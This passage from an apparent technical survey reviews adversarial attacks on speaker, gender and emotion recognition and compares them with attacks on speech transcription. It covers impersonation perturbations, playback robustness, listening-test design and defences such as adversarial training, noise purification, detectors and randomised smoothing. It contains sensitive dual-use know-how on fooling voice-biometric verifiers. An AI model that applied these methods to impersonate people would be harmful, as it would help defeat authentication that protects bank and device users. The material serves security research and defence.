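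Leaving some cells unchanged also makes the perturbation quieter overall, which could account for part of the gain. Unlike a masking limit, the mask doesn't limit how loud the perturbation can be within a cell. Park and Kim report no listening test, so it is unknown whether people would hear any difference.

### Changing the voice or the background

An attacker can also make an audible change that sounds ordinary. The SMACK attack, for example, alters the prosody (the pitch, rhythm and stress of the speech) by adjusting the prosody settings of a speech synthesiser. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) points out that the result resembles harmless speech, but people can plainly hear it.

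Jin, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, split a recording into codes for content, pitch, rhythm and timbre (the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch). They keep the content and timbre, and search over the pitch and rhythm codes, s:

minimise over s the loss J(D(c, s), t)

where c is the content code, t the desired output and D the network that turns the codes back into speech. There is no ε, because the new waveform need not resemble the old one sample by sample. The attack targeted transcription and succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 85% for a version that restyled the speech and then added noise. In the researchers' user study, listeners found the noise-free version more natural.

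Changing prosody seems to give an attacker less control over which speaker a model identifies. In Duan and colleagues' comparison, SMACK impersonated a speaker of the same gender 44% to 74% of the time in closed-set identification, but only 8% to 13% of the time when the score also had to reach a threshold. The approach has a more basic flaw against emotion models, because changing the pitch or rhythm can also change the emotion that people hear.

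Another option is to add sounds that people expect to hear, such as running water or an animal. Duan and colleagues chose 50 sounds from a collection of 200, shifted the pitch of each, and searched for the best mixture:

δ = γ₁δ₁ + γ₂δ₂ + … + γ₅₀δ₅₀

The search adjusts 50 weights instead of tens of thousands of samples. This leaves fewer ways to exploit one model's quirks, which may help explain why the mixtures transferred better. In a preliminary test, perturbations made of everyday sounds fooled both the substitute and the target in the same way 23% to 27% of the time, compared with 11% to 14% for noise. Natural sounds such as a brook generally worked better than music.

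The attacked recording need not contain speech. Wang and colleagues applied their masked attack to six-second pieces of classical music, and the x-vector system identified 91.5% of them as the chosen speaker. A listener would hear no person in these recordings, so it makes no sense to ask whether the speaker still sounds the same.

### What listeners reported

The main listening tests on speaker and emotion attacks asked different questions, so their percentages aren't comparable:

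| Test | Listeners | Question | Altered clips | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and Poellabauer | 10 | Is it natural? | 100% yes | white noise 100%, rebuilt clips 6% |
| Latif and colleagues | 5 | Can you tell it from the original? | 91–96% no | none |
| Chen and colleagues, quiet clips | 108 | Is there noise? | 20.2% yes | unaltered 10.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, loud clips | 108 | Is there noise? | 84.8% yes | unaltered 10.7% |
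| Chen and colleagues, speaker pairs | 161 | Is it the same speaker? | 54.6% yes | unaltered 53.7% |
| Duan and colleagues, second study | 45 | How alike are the speakers, from 1 to 7? | 5.4 | SMACK 4.6, QFA2SR 3.6 |

The listeners in Gong and Poellabauer's test judged all the noisy clips natural, whether the noise was adversarial or plain white. They evidently took "natural" to mean a real recording of a person, perhaps a noisy one. The researchers describe the perturbation as sounding like normal noise. The test is fair evidence that listeners still heard natural speech with the same gender and emotion, but it doesn't show that the change was inaudible.

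In clips rebuilt from mel-based features, listeners named the emotion correctly 84% of the time but the gender only 58%, so the test could detect serious damage to the voice. However, it included no unaltered clips for comparison.

Latif and colleagues tested clips with different amounts of added noise, so the results for clips with the loudest noise may be much poorer than the averages of 96% and 91%. The emotion model mislabelled 72% of the clips from one collection and 79% from the other.

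The crowd study of FAKEBOB is the most careful of these tests. Chen and colleagues recruited people online without telling them the study's purpose. As attention checks, they included silent clips and pairs of clips with one male and one female speaker, and they discarded the 38 of 307 questionnaires that failed these checks. The clips with the quieter perturbation (ε = 0.002) were made to be submitted directly as files. Listeners reported noise in them about twice as often as in unaltered clips, so some people could probably hear the perturbation. The clips with the louder perturbation (ε = 0.1) were made to still work when played through a loudspeaker, and most people heard noise in them.

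In the speaker test, each pair combined an ordinary recording with an altered or unaltered one. The shares of "same" answers were so close that Chen and colleagues conclude people can't tell the speakers of normal and altered voices apart. But listeners recognised two unaltered recordings of one speaker as the same person only 53.7% of the time, so they might have missed a real change.

The average also combines two different results. For the three pairs with a quiet perturbation, 64.9% of answers were "same", which implies about 49% for the six pairs with a loud one. There is no obvious reason for an altered voice to match better than an unaltered one, so the quiet clips' 11-point advantage over the unaltered clips probably comes from the choice of recordings. With so few pairs, a loss of similarity caused by the loud perturbation would be hard to distinguish from an effect of that choice.

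Chen and colleagues describe an earlier ABX test by Kreuk and colleagues. Listeners heard an original and an adversarial clip, then one of them again, and had to decide which it was. They were right 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the "original" had also gone through the conversion to features and back, so the test measures whether listeners could hear the perturbation, not how much the conversion changed the voice.

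In Duan and colleagues' second study, 45 new listeners rated clips from the finished attack. When the original speaker and the victim had the same gender, the average rating was 5.4, which was better than for either rival attack and close to the fitted model's prediction. The average fell to 4.8 when their genders differed. These scores support the claim that people still heard a similar speaker, but listeners may also have noticed a change.

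### What a convincing test needs

A listening test of whether a perturbation is inaudible needs some pairs of identical clips, because people asked to find a difference will sometimes report one that isn't there. In *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples*, 9 of the 30 pairs were identical. Including clips with ordinary noise of the same power as the perturbation would show whether the perturbation's shape makes it any less noticeable.

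*Dompteur* (2021), a paper on defending transcription, uses MUSHRA, a standard listening test for ranking audio quality. Listeners rate several versions of a recording against the original. These include an unlabelled copy of the original and a deliberately poor version, which identify listeners who can't hear the difference or aren't paying attention.

Listeners should wear headphones in a quiet room, since a laptop's loudspeaker or a passing car can hide a faint hiss. They also need to hear enough clips from enough speakers. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025), 200 volunteers with their own headphones heard clips from 1,000 pieces of music and chose which of two altered versions sounded more like the original. None of the voice tests above is comparable. Even a simple ABX test needs about 600 independent judgements to distinguish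 a true rate of 54% correct from guessing.

Researchers should test identity with voices the listeners know, such as those of colleagues, because people in the crowd study were unsure about strangers' voices.

Perceived emotion needs its own check, because even ordinary background noise can change it. *Best Practices for Noise-Based Augmentation* (2021) includes an evaluation of attacks that use only kinds of noise that leave human judgements of emotion unchanged. A blind comparison of original and altered clips should use a separate group of listeners for each version, so that nobody repeats an earlier answer.

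Tests of speaker and emotion attacks mostly don't check whether the altered audio makes listeners suspicious. *SirenAttack* (2019) asked people who heard noise in spoken commands where they thought it came from. About 10.5% found the altered clips noisy, but only 2.5% attributed the noise to the recording itself rather than to something else, such as the loudspeaker. People can evidently hear a perturbation without becoming suspicious, though they might be more suspicious if warned about such attacks.

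### The price of each advantage

No perturbation in these tests both went unnoticed by listeners and fooled a speaker-recognition model unfamiliar to the attacker when played through a loudspeaker. FAKEBOB shows why doing both is difficult. Its perturbation had 0.07% of the speech's power when the attack could query its target and submit a file, but about 21% for transfer to Microsoft's Azure and 10% to 25% for playback in a room.

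When played aloud at one metre, 76% to 100% of the louder clips fooled Chen and colleagues' own systems. On Azure, 70% worked, but the researchers played only clips that had already worked as files. In open-set identification on the i-vector system, the success rate fell from 100% at one metre to 70% at two, 40% at four and 10% at eight. A still stronger perturbation could offset some of this drop, but people nearby would be more likely to notice it.

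Masking doesn't fully hide an attack that has to survive echoes, because such an attack needs a strong, stable pattern and masking limits its strength at each moment and frequency. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), which concerns transcription, listeners heard noise in 6% of clean clips and in every clip built to survive playback. Masking reduced the second figure only to 83%. It also helped little in the 2023 listening test on transcription attacks, where listeners rated 2% of the playback-resistant clips as clean without masking and 6% with it.

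Everyday sounds offer a better bargain if the attacker can accept an audible change. On commercial smart speakers, Duan and colleagues' attack succeeded 53% of the time with such sounds, 33% with pitch-shifted speech and 29% with noise. To weigh transfer against how similar the speakers sound, they divide the share of clips that transfer, m, by the loss in the predicted rating, R:

transfer–perception ratio = m / (8 − R)

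The ratio helps an attacker choose between sounds, but it can give very different attacks the same score. A perturbation that transfers a quarter of the time with a perfect rating of 7 scores 0.25, and so does one that always transfers but has a rating of only 4.

Neither number reflects the setting. The sound of a brook in a voice message is unremarkable if the sender might be out walking, but in a call supposedly made from an office it could attract more attention than a faint hiss. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) suggests using birdsong as the source recording, or playing the clip over a telephone, where people already expect poor sound.

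## How these attacks differ from attacks on transcription

A speaker, gender or emotion model gives one answer for a whole clip. A transcription model produces a string of characters, and an attacker who wants a particular sentence has to get every character right and in order. This difference affects how loud the perturbation has to be, whether one perturbation works on many recordings, and how well it transfers to other models.

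### A sentence instead of a label

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, showed how to alter a recording so that a system transcribes it as any chosen phrase. They attacked DeepSpeech, a recurrent network that cuts speech into 50 frames a second. For each frame, it assigns a probability to each letter, a space and a "blank". To turn one symbol per frame into text, the system merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so different sequences can give the same text. Over three frames, five sequences spell "no": nno, noo, no–, n–o and –no, where the dash is a blank.

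The probability of a target phrase t is a sum over all the sequences π that spell it:

P(t | x) = Σ_π p₁(π₁) · p₂(π₂) · … · pₙ(πₙ)

Here n is the number of frames, and pᵢ(πᵢ) is the probability that the network gives in frame i to that frame's symbol in the sequence. This method is called connectionist temporal classification (CTC), and its loss is −log P(t | x). The attack is

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC(x + δ, t), with the peak of δ below a limit

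Because the loss covers every possible sequence, the attacker does not have to decide in advance which frame should produce which letter. After each success, the attack lowers the limit and continues until it finds no quieter solution. Carlini and Wagner tried ten target phrases on each of 100 clips, and all 1,000 attempts produced exactly the chosen text. On average, the perturbation's peak was 31 dB below the speech's peak.

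The CTC loss keeps strengthening letters that are already correct, which wastes some of the perturbation. A second version therefore fixes one sequence π and adds up how far the strongest rival symbol leads in each frame:

Σᵢ cᵢ · max(max over s ≠ πᵢ of pᵢ(s) − pᵢ(πᵢ), 0)

A frame adds nothing to the loss once its intended symbol is the most probable. The paper prints the subtraction in the reverse order, which must be a mistake. This loss lowered the average peak of the added noise to 38 dB below the speech, but the result is reliable only against systems that take the most probable symbol in each frame. Many systems compare whole candidate texts instead.

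For a three-second clip, this loss has 150 terms. The corresponding loss for speaker identification has one term, the amount by which the strongest rival speaker's score exceeds the target's. Transcription also has far more possible targets. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) count about 10²⁶ sequences of five English words. Picking one of them takes about 87 bits of information, compared with 7 bits for one of 109 speakers and 2 bits for one of four emotions.

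### What each model ignores

Chen and colleagues expected attacks designed for transcription to work poorly on speaker recognition, because each type of model suppresses the information the other relies on. Defences may not carry over either, since four borrowed from transcription had little effect on FAKEBOB, an attack on speaker recognition.

*The Faults in our ASRs* (2020), a survey of attacks on both kinds of system, argues nearly the opposite, that an attack on transcription will generally work unchanged on speaker identification because the two systems share stages such as feature extraction. This is plausible for attacks that exploit a shared stage, and the same optimisation methods work on both systems. But an altered recording that fools one system won't necessarily fool the other.

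The nearly perpendicular gradients in *DUAP* support Chen and colleagues, though less strongly than they seem to. Let g_T be the gradient of the transcription loss and g_S that of the speaker loss. A small step of −η · g_T changes the speaker loss by about

−η (g_S · g_T) = −η ‖g_S‖ ‖g_T‖ cos φ

which is close to zero when the angle φ between them is close to 90°. The two attacks therefore don't interfere with each other. But one second of audio has 16,000 samples, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of only about 0.008. Gradients of any two unrelated tasks would probably look perpendicular, so the result doesn't prove that the models rely on separate features.

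*DUAP* also provides more direct evidence by testing four earlier universal perturbations on the task they were not designed for. The two designed for speaker recognition made transcription systems get at least half the characters wrong in at most 7.3% of recordings on any of the five systems tested. The two designed for transcription made speaker models report the chosen person in at most 3.4% of recordings, except in one case, where an i-vector system did so in 58.6%. The low figures for the transcription perturbations are weaker evidence, because the test counted a success only when the model reported one chosen speaker out of 81. A perturbation that made the model report a random wrong speaker would also have scored close to zero.

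### Length, timing and thresholds

An attack on transcription needs a clip long enough to hold the target text, a limit that doesn't apply when the target is a speaker or emotion label. DeepSpeech can output at most 50 characters a second, and Carlini and Wagner needed perturbations as loud as 18 dB below the speech to reach that rate. In their ordinary tests, each extra character required about 0.1 dB more distortion, while a longer source recording made the attack easier.

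In an attack on speaker or emotion recognition, a longer clip gives the attacker more samples to alter, all of which affect the same output, but it also contains more of the genuine voice, which the alterations must outweigh. It is therefore unclear how much length helps. Measuring this would require attacking the same recordings cut to different lengths, which the main studies of these attacks did not do.

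Timing also matters less for speaker recognition. An x-vector network averages over the clip, so a cue can affect the result wherever it occurs, and Xie and colleagues could repeat a one-second perturbation. A universal perturbation that forces a chosen sentence into a transcript has to produce each letter at the right time and drown out whatever the person is saying. One that *DUAP* re-tested had about 150 times the power of the speech. A universal speaker perturbation in the same comparison had less than 1% of the speech's power and still succeeded 99% of the time on the model it was built for.

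Merely disrupting a transcript takes much less. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested a universal perturbation with 1% of the speech's power on a wav2vec 2.0 transcription model. It covered only three seconds of each recording but raised the word error rate from 2% to 13.8% on average.

Their own attack adapts to the speaker in real time. A language model predicts the next words from the start of a sentence, and the attack uses this prediction to design a perturbation for the following three seconds. This raised the error rate to as much as 35.6%. A version that used the transcription model's own text for those three seconds, instead of a prediction, reached only 23.5% under the same conditions. The attack's success may therefore depend little on predicting the right words.

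Thresholds make speaker attacks harder because the attacker has to reach a minimum score. Transcription models and closed-set speaker systems have no such minimum, since they always return their best guess. Duan and colleagues' parrot training, for example, succeeded clearly less often where a threshold applied. A transcript can also be useful when only partly right, whereas a verifier either accepts or rejects.

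On the other hand, an attacker can use a verifier's score to guide changes to a recording. *The Faults in our ASRs* reports that attacks that estimate gradients by querying a transcription system needed hundreds of thousands of queries per recording. FAKEBOB needed only a few thousand.

### Why chosen sentences transfer poorly

*The Faults in our ASRs* tested whether attacks on transcription transfer between copies of DeepSpeech trained on the same data. The researchers altered recordings of ordinary speech so that one copy transcribed them as commands such as "open the door". None of the 17,243 altered recordings produced the command on another copy, even when the copies had identical settings and the same random seed. The command wasn't among the other copies' ten most likely transcripts either. A second attack, based on projected gradient descent, produced 239,968 recordings, and none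 of them transferred. The paper attributes these failures to small random differences in how graphics cards carry out the training.

Transfer became possible when the target was close to the model's original transcript. With the second most likely transcript as the target, 6.5% of quiet examples and 40% of louder ones transferred. With the third most likely, the rates fell to 3% and 31%.

Olivier and colleagues suggest that precise targets transfer poorly because they depend on more of a model's features, all of which a second model has to share. They tested this on an image classifier by dictating its second, third and lower choices as well as its first. Success on the attacked model stayed above 95%, while transfer fell from over 30% to about 10%, the level of chance. They also tried an easy target in speech, adding the word "But" to the start of the correct transcript, which transferred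 18% of the time.

Their main experiment contradicted the earlier view. They built attacks on two self-supervised networks, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, and tested them on 12 other transcription models. In the table, their rates for whole sentences are shares of words, not recordings.

| Source | Target | Tested on | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Faults in our ASRs* | chosen command | retrained copies of DeepSpeech | 0% |
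| Olivier and colleagues | "But" at the start | other models of the same design | 18% |
| Olivier and colleagues | chosen sentence | self-supervised, similar pretraining data | 50–81% |
| Olivier and colleagues | chosen sentence | self-supervised, other pretraining data | 20–22% |
| Olivier and colleagues | chosen sentence | not self-supervised | 6–7.5% |
| Chen and colleagues (FAKEBOB) | chosen speaker | nine other speaker systems | 34–68% |

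The likely reason is that self-supervised training hides parts of the audio and makes the network predict them, so it has to learn nearly everything in the signal. A network trained only to transcribe can use any set of cues that is sufficient for the task, and two such networks may rely on different ones. Olivier and colleagues also had to randomly switch off parts of the attacked networks while building the perturbation, because without this step the examples stopped transferring.

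Other researchers put more weight on the perturbation or the model's design. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that a perturbation's robustness may matter more than the similarity of the models. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, identify six factors, including recurrent layers, the type of acoustic features and vocabulary size.

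Speaker attacks and transcription attacks therefore no longer differ in whether they transfer. The sentences that reached 50–81% used perturbations 30 dB quieter than the speech, while FAKEBOB needed much louder ones to reach the rate in the table. Transfer seems to depend at least as much on how closely the two models are related as on the task.

The real-time attack of Xie, Cullen and colleagues does not aim for a particular transcription, which should help it transfer to other models. In results from 2026, the attack, built on wav2vec 2.0, raised HuBERT's word error rate from 2% to between 9% and 19% with no delay. On Whisper-small, which has a different design and training method, error rates stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of the normal 4%.

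### When a transcription attack changes the voice

Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack* that attacks on transcription often change the recognised speaker too, which implies that transcription and speaker models use some of the same cues. They took one recording from each of 109 English speakers and used Carlini and Wagner's method to make DeepSpeech output 16 different phrases, with no term for the speaker in the loss.

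They then compared each altered recording with the original, using two speaker-embedding networks, ECAPA-TDNN and a ResNet. For every phrase, they set the threshold so that 0.1% of pairs from different speakers matched. The table shows how many same-speaker pairs still matched, for the ten phrases with published figures.

| Target phrase | Characters | Same-speaker pairs | ECAPA-TDNN | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
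| yes | 3 | 109 | 100% | 100% |
| open the door | 13 | 109 | 100% | 100% |
| do go big bag dig | 17 | 109 | 100% | 100% |
| call emergency services | 23 | 109 | 97.2% | 98.2% |
| shhh she sees the sea fish | 26 | 109 | 99.1% | 100% |
| glib jocks quiz nymph… | 34 | 95 | 84.2% | 95.8% |
| pack my box with… | 39 | 95 | 86.3% | 94.7% |
| the quick brown fox… | 44 | 109 | 90.8% | 98.2% |
| just before twilight the wizard… | 108 | 81 | 44.4% | 71.6% |
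| quantum driven flux engines… | 123 | 47 | 68.1% | 74.5% |

The 44% is for a long pangram, a sentence containing every letter of the alphabet. The figure is striking because each altered clip only had to match the clip it came from, which is easier than the normal verification task of comparing two separate recordings of a person.

Dar and colleagues call this "identity drift" and attribute it partly to the sounds in the target phrase, especially fricatives such as "s" and "sh". The table offers little support for this explanation. The phrase about the sea fish is full of fricatives and hardly moved the embeddings, and the rates broadly fall as the phrases get longer.

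Longer phrases also needed stronger perturbations. The signal-to-noise ratio was about 40 dB for the quietest perturbations but only about 15 dB for the long pangram, a roughly 300-fold increase in noise power relative to the speech. Noise alone could produce much of the drift. A recording's similarity to itself is 1, the maximum, so any change can only lower it. For small perturbations of the same shape, the drop is proportional to their power.

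Dar and colleagues do not report testing ordinary noise of the same loudness, or a perturbation for "yes" as strong as the one for the pangram. Their experiment therefore shows that transcription attacks can disturb speaker recognition, but not that the target phrase or its sounds cause the disturbance.

The falling number of pairs is another problem. Only 47 of the 109 speakers remained for the phrase about flux engines, and the paper doesn't explain why. If the missing recordings were those that needed the most noise, the remaining ones would understate the drift. With so few speakers, the threshold also depends on about two of the 2,162 different-speaker pairs. This may be why the longest phrase in the table did better than the pangram.

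Drift is also not impersonation. The altered recordings moved away from their speakers, but no one had steered them towards anybody in particular.

### Changing the text and the speaker together

A voice assistant may check both what a person says and who is speaking, so fooling only one model may achieve nothing. *DUAP* attacks both with a single universal perturbation, by minimising

L_text + 5 · L_speaker + 0.003 · L_masking

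The first term of the loss function pushes every recording towards one fixed sentence, the second pushes it towards one chosen speaker, and the third penalises sound above the masking limit. Speaker recognition failed almost every time. Transcription failed for all recordings on Whisper-small and DeepSpeech2, for 84% on services from Tencent and Alibaba, and for 60% on iFlytek's.

*DUAP* counted a speaker model as fooled only if it identified the speaker as the person the attacker chose, but counted a transcription model as fooled if at least half the characters in its transcript were wrong. An attack could therefore succeed by both measures and still not open a voice-controlled smart lock, because the lock would accept the attacker as its owner but garble the command. The two rates also come from separate sets of recordings, 150 for transcription and 800 for speakers, so they don't show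 how often one recording fooled both kinds of model.

Most of the noise came from the attack on the text. Removing the text term improved the signal-to-noise ratio from −7 to 3.3 dB but lowered the speaker attack's success rate from 99.9% to 82.1%. The masking term barely changed the ratio or the predicted sound quality.

Unlike an attacker who targets transcription, an impersonator often needs to change the recognised speaker while keeping the words intact. Some speaker verification systems require the customer to read a new text aloud each time, which defeats a replayed recording of the victim. *Attack on practical speaker verification system using universal adversarial perturbations* (2021) describes a way around this check. The attacker reads the text aloud while a loudspeaker plays a universal perturbation, which the researchers optimised to affect the speaker model but not the transcription.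 In their physical test, every attempt passed as the target speaker, and the word error rate rose by only 3.55%.

A loud perturbation also damages the words unless they are protected, which is why the privacy tool V-Cloak needed a term to preserve them. *DUAP*'s tests of speaker perturbations could have missed milder damage, because a transcript counted as disrupted only when half its characters were wrong.

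## Defences and how well they hold

Adding noise to a recording or compressing it is often enough to spoil a perturbation fitted to one model, so nearly any defence looks good against attacks made before it was in place. A fairer test is adaptive evaluation, in which the attacker knows the defence and builds the perturbation with it running.

If an operator puts a processing step P in front of a speaker model f, an attacker who doesn't know about P follows the gradient of J(f(x), y), while one who does follows the gradient of J(f(P(x)), y), treating P as another layer of the network. If P adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws of the noise, just as an attack meant for playback averages over many rooms. If P rounds the samples, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, but the attacker can compute the gradient as though P had left the recording unchanged.

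### Training on altered recordings

Adversarial training changes the model itself. It looks for parameters w that make the average loss small on the worst permitted version of each recording:

minimise over w the average of [max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(x + δ, y; w)]

Adversarial training nests the attacker's optimisation problem inside the designer's. Nobody can solve the attacker's problem exactly, so each training update approximates a solution by running an attack on the training recordings against the current model. A ten-step attack adds ten rounds of backpropagation to each update.

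In *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, Jati and colleagues compared three ways of training their 251-speaker model. Two used adversarial training, with half of each batch clean and half altered. The third added a smoothness penalty for cases where a small change to the input changes the output too much. The table shows the model's accuracy, with ε = 0.002 for every attack except the last, which has no fixed limit.

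| Training | Clean speech | One-step attack | Carlini–Wagner, L∞ | Gradient descent, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 25% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| On one-step attacks | 82% | 20% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| With smoothness penalty | 96% | 44% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| On ten-step gradient descent | 92% | 73% | 58% | 43% | 9% |

Training on one-step attacks lowered accuracy on clean speech by 12 points and left the model slightly worse against that same attack. Training on projected gradient descent was clearly the best method and lowered clean accuracy by only 2 points. The resulting model's accuracy was about 48% against 10 attack steps, 45% against 20 and 43% against 100, so more steps would probably have made little difference. The 43% is also fairly reliable because the attack ran on the trained model itself, with no separate defence for the attacker to overlook.

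Even so, the attack succeeded more than half the time. The protection also depended heavily on the kind of attack. Jati and colleagues suggest that the model did badly against the L2 attack because its training limited the change to each sample instead of the overall change. But an attack with no fixed limit can keep increasing its perturbation, so it would be more useful to know how much louder the perturbation had to be.

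The best-known figure for emotion recognition comes from Gao and colleagues, whose voice distortions cut one model's accuracy from 78.1% to 8.7%. After adding correctly labelled distorted clips to the training data, they reported an accuracy of 64.6%, a loss of 13.5 points instead of 69.4.

This evidence is much weaker than it seems. The distortions had fixed settings, so there was no inner maximisation, and the attacker had no chance to adapt to the new model. The paper also leaves unclear whether the 64.6% refers to distorted or unaltered test clips. If the clips were unaltered, the 13.5 points are a loss caused by the training, not the damage that remains after it. Training on all three distortions gave a lower figure than training on any one of them, which gave 67% to 68%. In any case, the experiment did not test small perturbations built from gradients.

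### Four defences borrowed from transcription

Retraining a model is expensive, so many operators would prefer to clean up the recording before the model processes it. The paper on FAKEBOB, the attack guided by a system's scores, tested four defences that had shown promise for transcription. It used an open-set system that wrongly rejected 4.2% of genuine recordings and that FAKEBOB fooled 99% of the time.

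One defence, audio squeezing, lowers the sampling rate and then restores it. At 90% of the original rate, it cut the FAKEBOB attack's success from 99% to 17% and raised false rejections only to 6%. The attack's success fell only for recordings that had barely crossed the threshold. When the attacker had built in a larger margin κ, it stayed at 99%. When the researchers ran FAKEBOB with the defence in place, at half the original rate, the attack needed fewer queries than it had without squeezing, probably because squeezing had made the recogniser less accurate.

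A median filter replaces each sample with the median of the samples around it. It could stop almost all the low-margin adversarial recordings, but only at settings that rejected at least 35% of genuine ones, and it too failed against larger margins. A seven-sample filter slowed FAKEBOB but didn't prevent it from reaching 90% success, which took up to 250 rounds of queries with the filter and 90 without it.

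Rounding the samples to coarse steps failed because the system's speech detector no longer found any voiced speech, even in genuine recordings, so the system returned no result.

The remaining defence transcribes the first four-fifths of a recording and compares the result with the first four-fifths of the full transcript. A sentence that an attacker has forced into a transcript tends to change when the recording is cut short, so the two transcripts differ. FAKEBOB does not alter the words, and the test detected it no better than guessing.

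The filters probably protect transcription better than speaker recognition because a little damage anywhere in the attack can ruin the sentence the attacker wants transcribed. In speaker recognition, damage lowers the similarity score gradually, so an attack that starts well above the threshold can still succeed.

### Adding noise on purpose

More recent methods, known as purification, try to remove the perturbation with a neural network. Passing the recording through a neural codec discards fine detail. A diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into speech step by step, offers another way. The purifier mixes some noise n into the recording,

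x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · n

and the model then removes the noise, ideally along with the perturbation.

In July 2026, Bai and colleagues tested whether the protection from AudioPure, a diffusion purifier, comes from adding noise or from removing it again. On ECAPA-TDNN, under 50 steps of the momentum attack, AudioPure cut the equal error rate from 69.35% to 3.85%. Adding the noise without removing it cut the rate to 4.05%, so the diffusion model, which removes the noise, contributed almost nothing.

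Adding noise helps defend against the attack, even though random noise hardly affects a model's output. This is probably because the adversarial perturbation changes the mel features most in frequency bands where the speech is nearly silent, and noise fills those bands. The noise here was also much stronger than the perturbation. Its typical amplitude was about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the attack could change a sample by at most 0.0009.

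Bai and colleagues therefore dropped the diffusion model and trained a network to choose part of the noise. In their positive-incentive noise predictor, the noise is

λ · u(x) + √(1 − λ²) · n

where u(x) is the network's rescaled output for recording x, n is random and λ = 0.7. Training minimises

max(0, m − s(x, x̂)) + max(0, m − s(x, x̂ₐ))

plus a small penalty on the noise's energy. Here x̂ and x̂ₐ are the purified versions of the clean and attacked recordings, s is the similarity of their voice embeddings to the clean original's, and m is 0.9. The network thus learns noise that hides the perturbation but keeps the speaker recognisable.

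The table gives equal error rates on ECAPA-TDNN for the 50-step momentum attack. An "aware" attacker computes gradients through the purifier as well as the verifier.

| Purifier | Clean speech | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | – |
| DAC (codec) | 1.70% | 18.85% | not tested |
| SpeechTokenizer (codec) | 2.50% | 9.85% | not tested |
| Plain noise | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
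| AudioPure | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| Learned noise, one step | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% |
| Learned noise, two steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |

Plain noise works as well as any other defence in the table when the attacker is unaware of the defence. The learned noise does less harm to clean speech, though, and runs more than three times as fast as AudioPure. Without retraining, it also reduced the equal error rates of three other verifiers under attack from 57–70% to 0.7–2.9%. Purified speech sounds poor, with a PESQ score of about 1.6 for the one-step version, but that hardly matters if only the verifier receives it.

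The defences rank differently when the attacker knows about them. Plain noise fails, and so does a simpler version of the learned noise, at 53.3%. The two-step version does best, but the verifier's equal error rate is still 9.35%, which means it accepts about one impostor in eleven.

Even these figures may overstate how well the defence works. Bai and colleagues tested only one kind of attack that takes the defence into account, on one verifier, and they don't mention averaging the gradient over several draws of noise. The gap between plain noise and AudioPure is also puzzling, since the same paper shows that AudioPure's denoiser adds almost no protection against an attacker unaware of the defence. The denoiser may only make the gradient harder to follow, without making the system safer.

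The 41.6% may instead be too high. A perturbation that works through random noise should normally work without it too, but the recordings built against plain noise gave an equal error rate of only 2.4% on the verifier alone. This could be because the attack and the test used the same draw of noise, which a real attacker couldn't count on.

All the purifiers in the table also cut FAKEBOB's success rate, from 76.6% to between 2.4% and 5.7%. But Bai and colleagues describe defence-aware tests only for the gradient attacks, so the FAKEBOB recordings were probably made against the unprotected verifier. In practice, FAKEBOB queries the system it is attacking, including any defence.

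### Detecting the attack

A purifier can also serve as an alarm. The system scores the recording before and after purification and flags it if the difference

|s(x) − s(P(x))|

is too large, where s(x) is now the recording's similarity to the enrolled voice. Clean speech should keep roughly the same score, while an adversarial example should lose the score it gained from the perturbation. With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean recordings, Bai and colleagues caught 96.6% of attacked ones using their learned noise, 96.0% using a codec and 94.6% using plain noise. The attackers in this test were unaware of the check. One who knew about it could try to keep both scores high at once.

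The method also weakens when the attacker built the perturbation using a different model, because the recording then usually shifts the defender's score less. Wang and colleagues measured this on AdvSV 2.0, a set of about 630,000 attacked recordings, including those from their playback tests. A detector that re-synthesised the speech and compared scores missed 30% of the attacks and flagged 12% of genuine recordings. Some of those misses were harmless, since a recording that barely changes the score may not have fooled the verifier.

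Their own detector doesn't use the verifier's score. It learns what genuine speech looks like and treats anything else as suspect. In its basic form, a network turns each genuine recording into a point z, and training looks for a small sphere, with centre c and radius ρ, that contains most of the points:

minimise ρ² + average of max(0, ‖z − c‖² − ρ²)

The detector treats any recording outside the sphere as an attack. It needs no attacked recordings for training, so it can't become too specialised in known attacks, but it can do so in the kind of speech it was trained on. A version trained on audiobooks flagged 8% of genuine audiobook clips as attacks, and 66% of genuine clips from YouTube.

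The final version of the detector aligns the two kinds of speech during training and uses several layers of a pretrained network. Its equal error rate was 11.2%, compared with 19.8% for the detector that compares scores. It still flagged 20% of the genuine YouTube clips, which would be far too many for a bank. It might do worse on telephone calls, because it has never been aligned with them.

The detector may also be partly recognising playback instead of perturbations, because about 93% of the recordings in AdvSV 2.0 had passed through a loudspeaker and a phone, while the genuine speech had not. Testing it on unaltered speech played through the same equipment would have shown whether this was happening. Wang and colleagues also did not test the detector against an attacker who knew about it.

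### A guarantee, within a small radius

Every result so far depends on which attacks somebody thought to try. Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee instead. The system makes many copies of the recording, adds fresh Gaussian noise of strength σ to each, and returns the most common answer:

g(x) = the label c with the highest P(f(x + n) = c)

Suppose the winning label has probability p, and p is more than one half. Then no perturbation with an L2 norm smaller than

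R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

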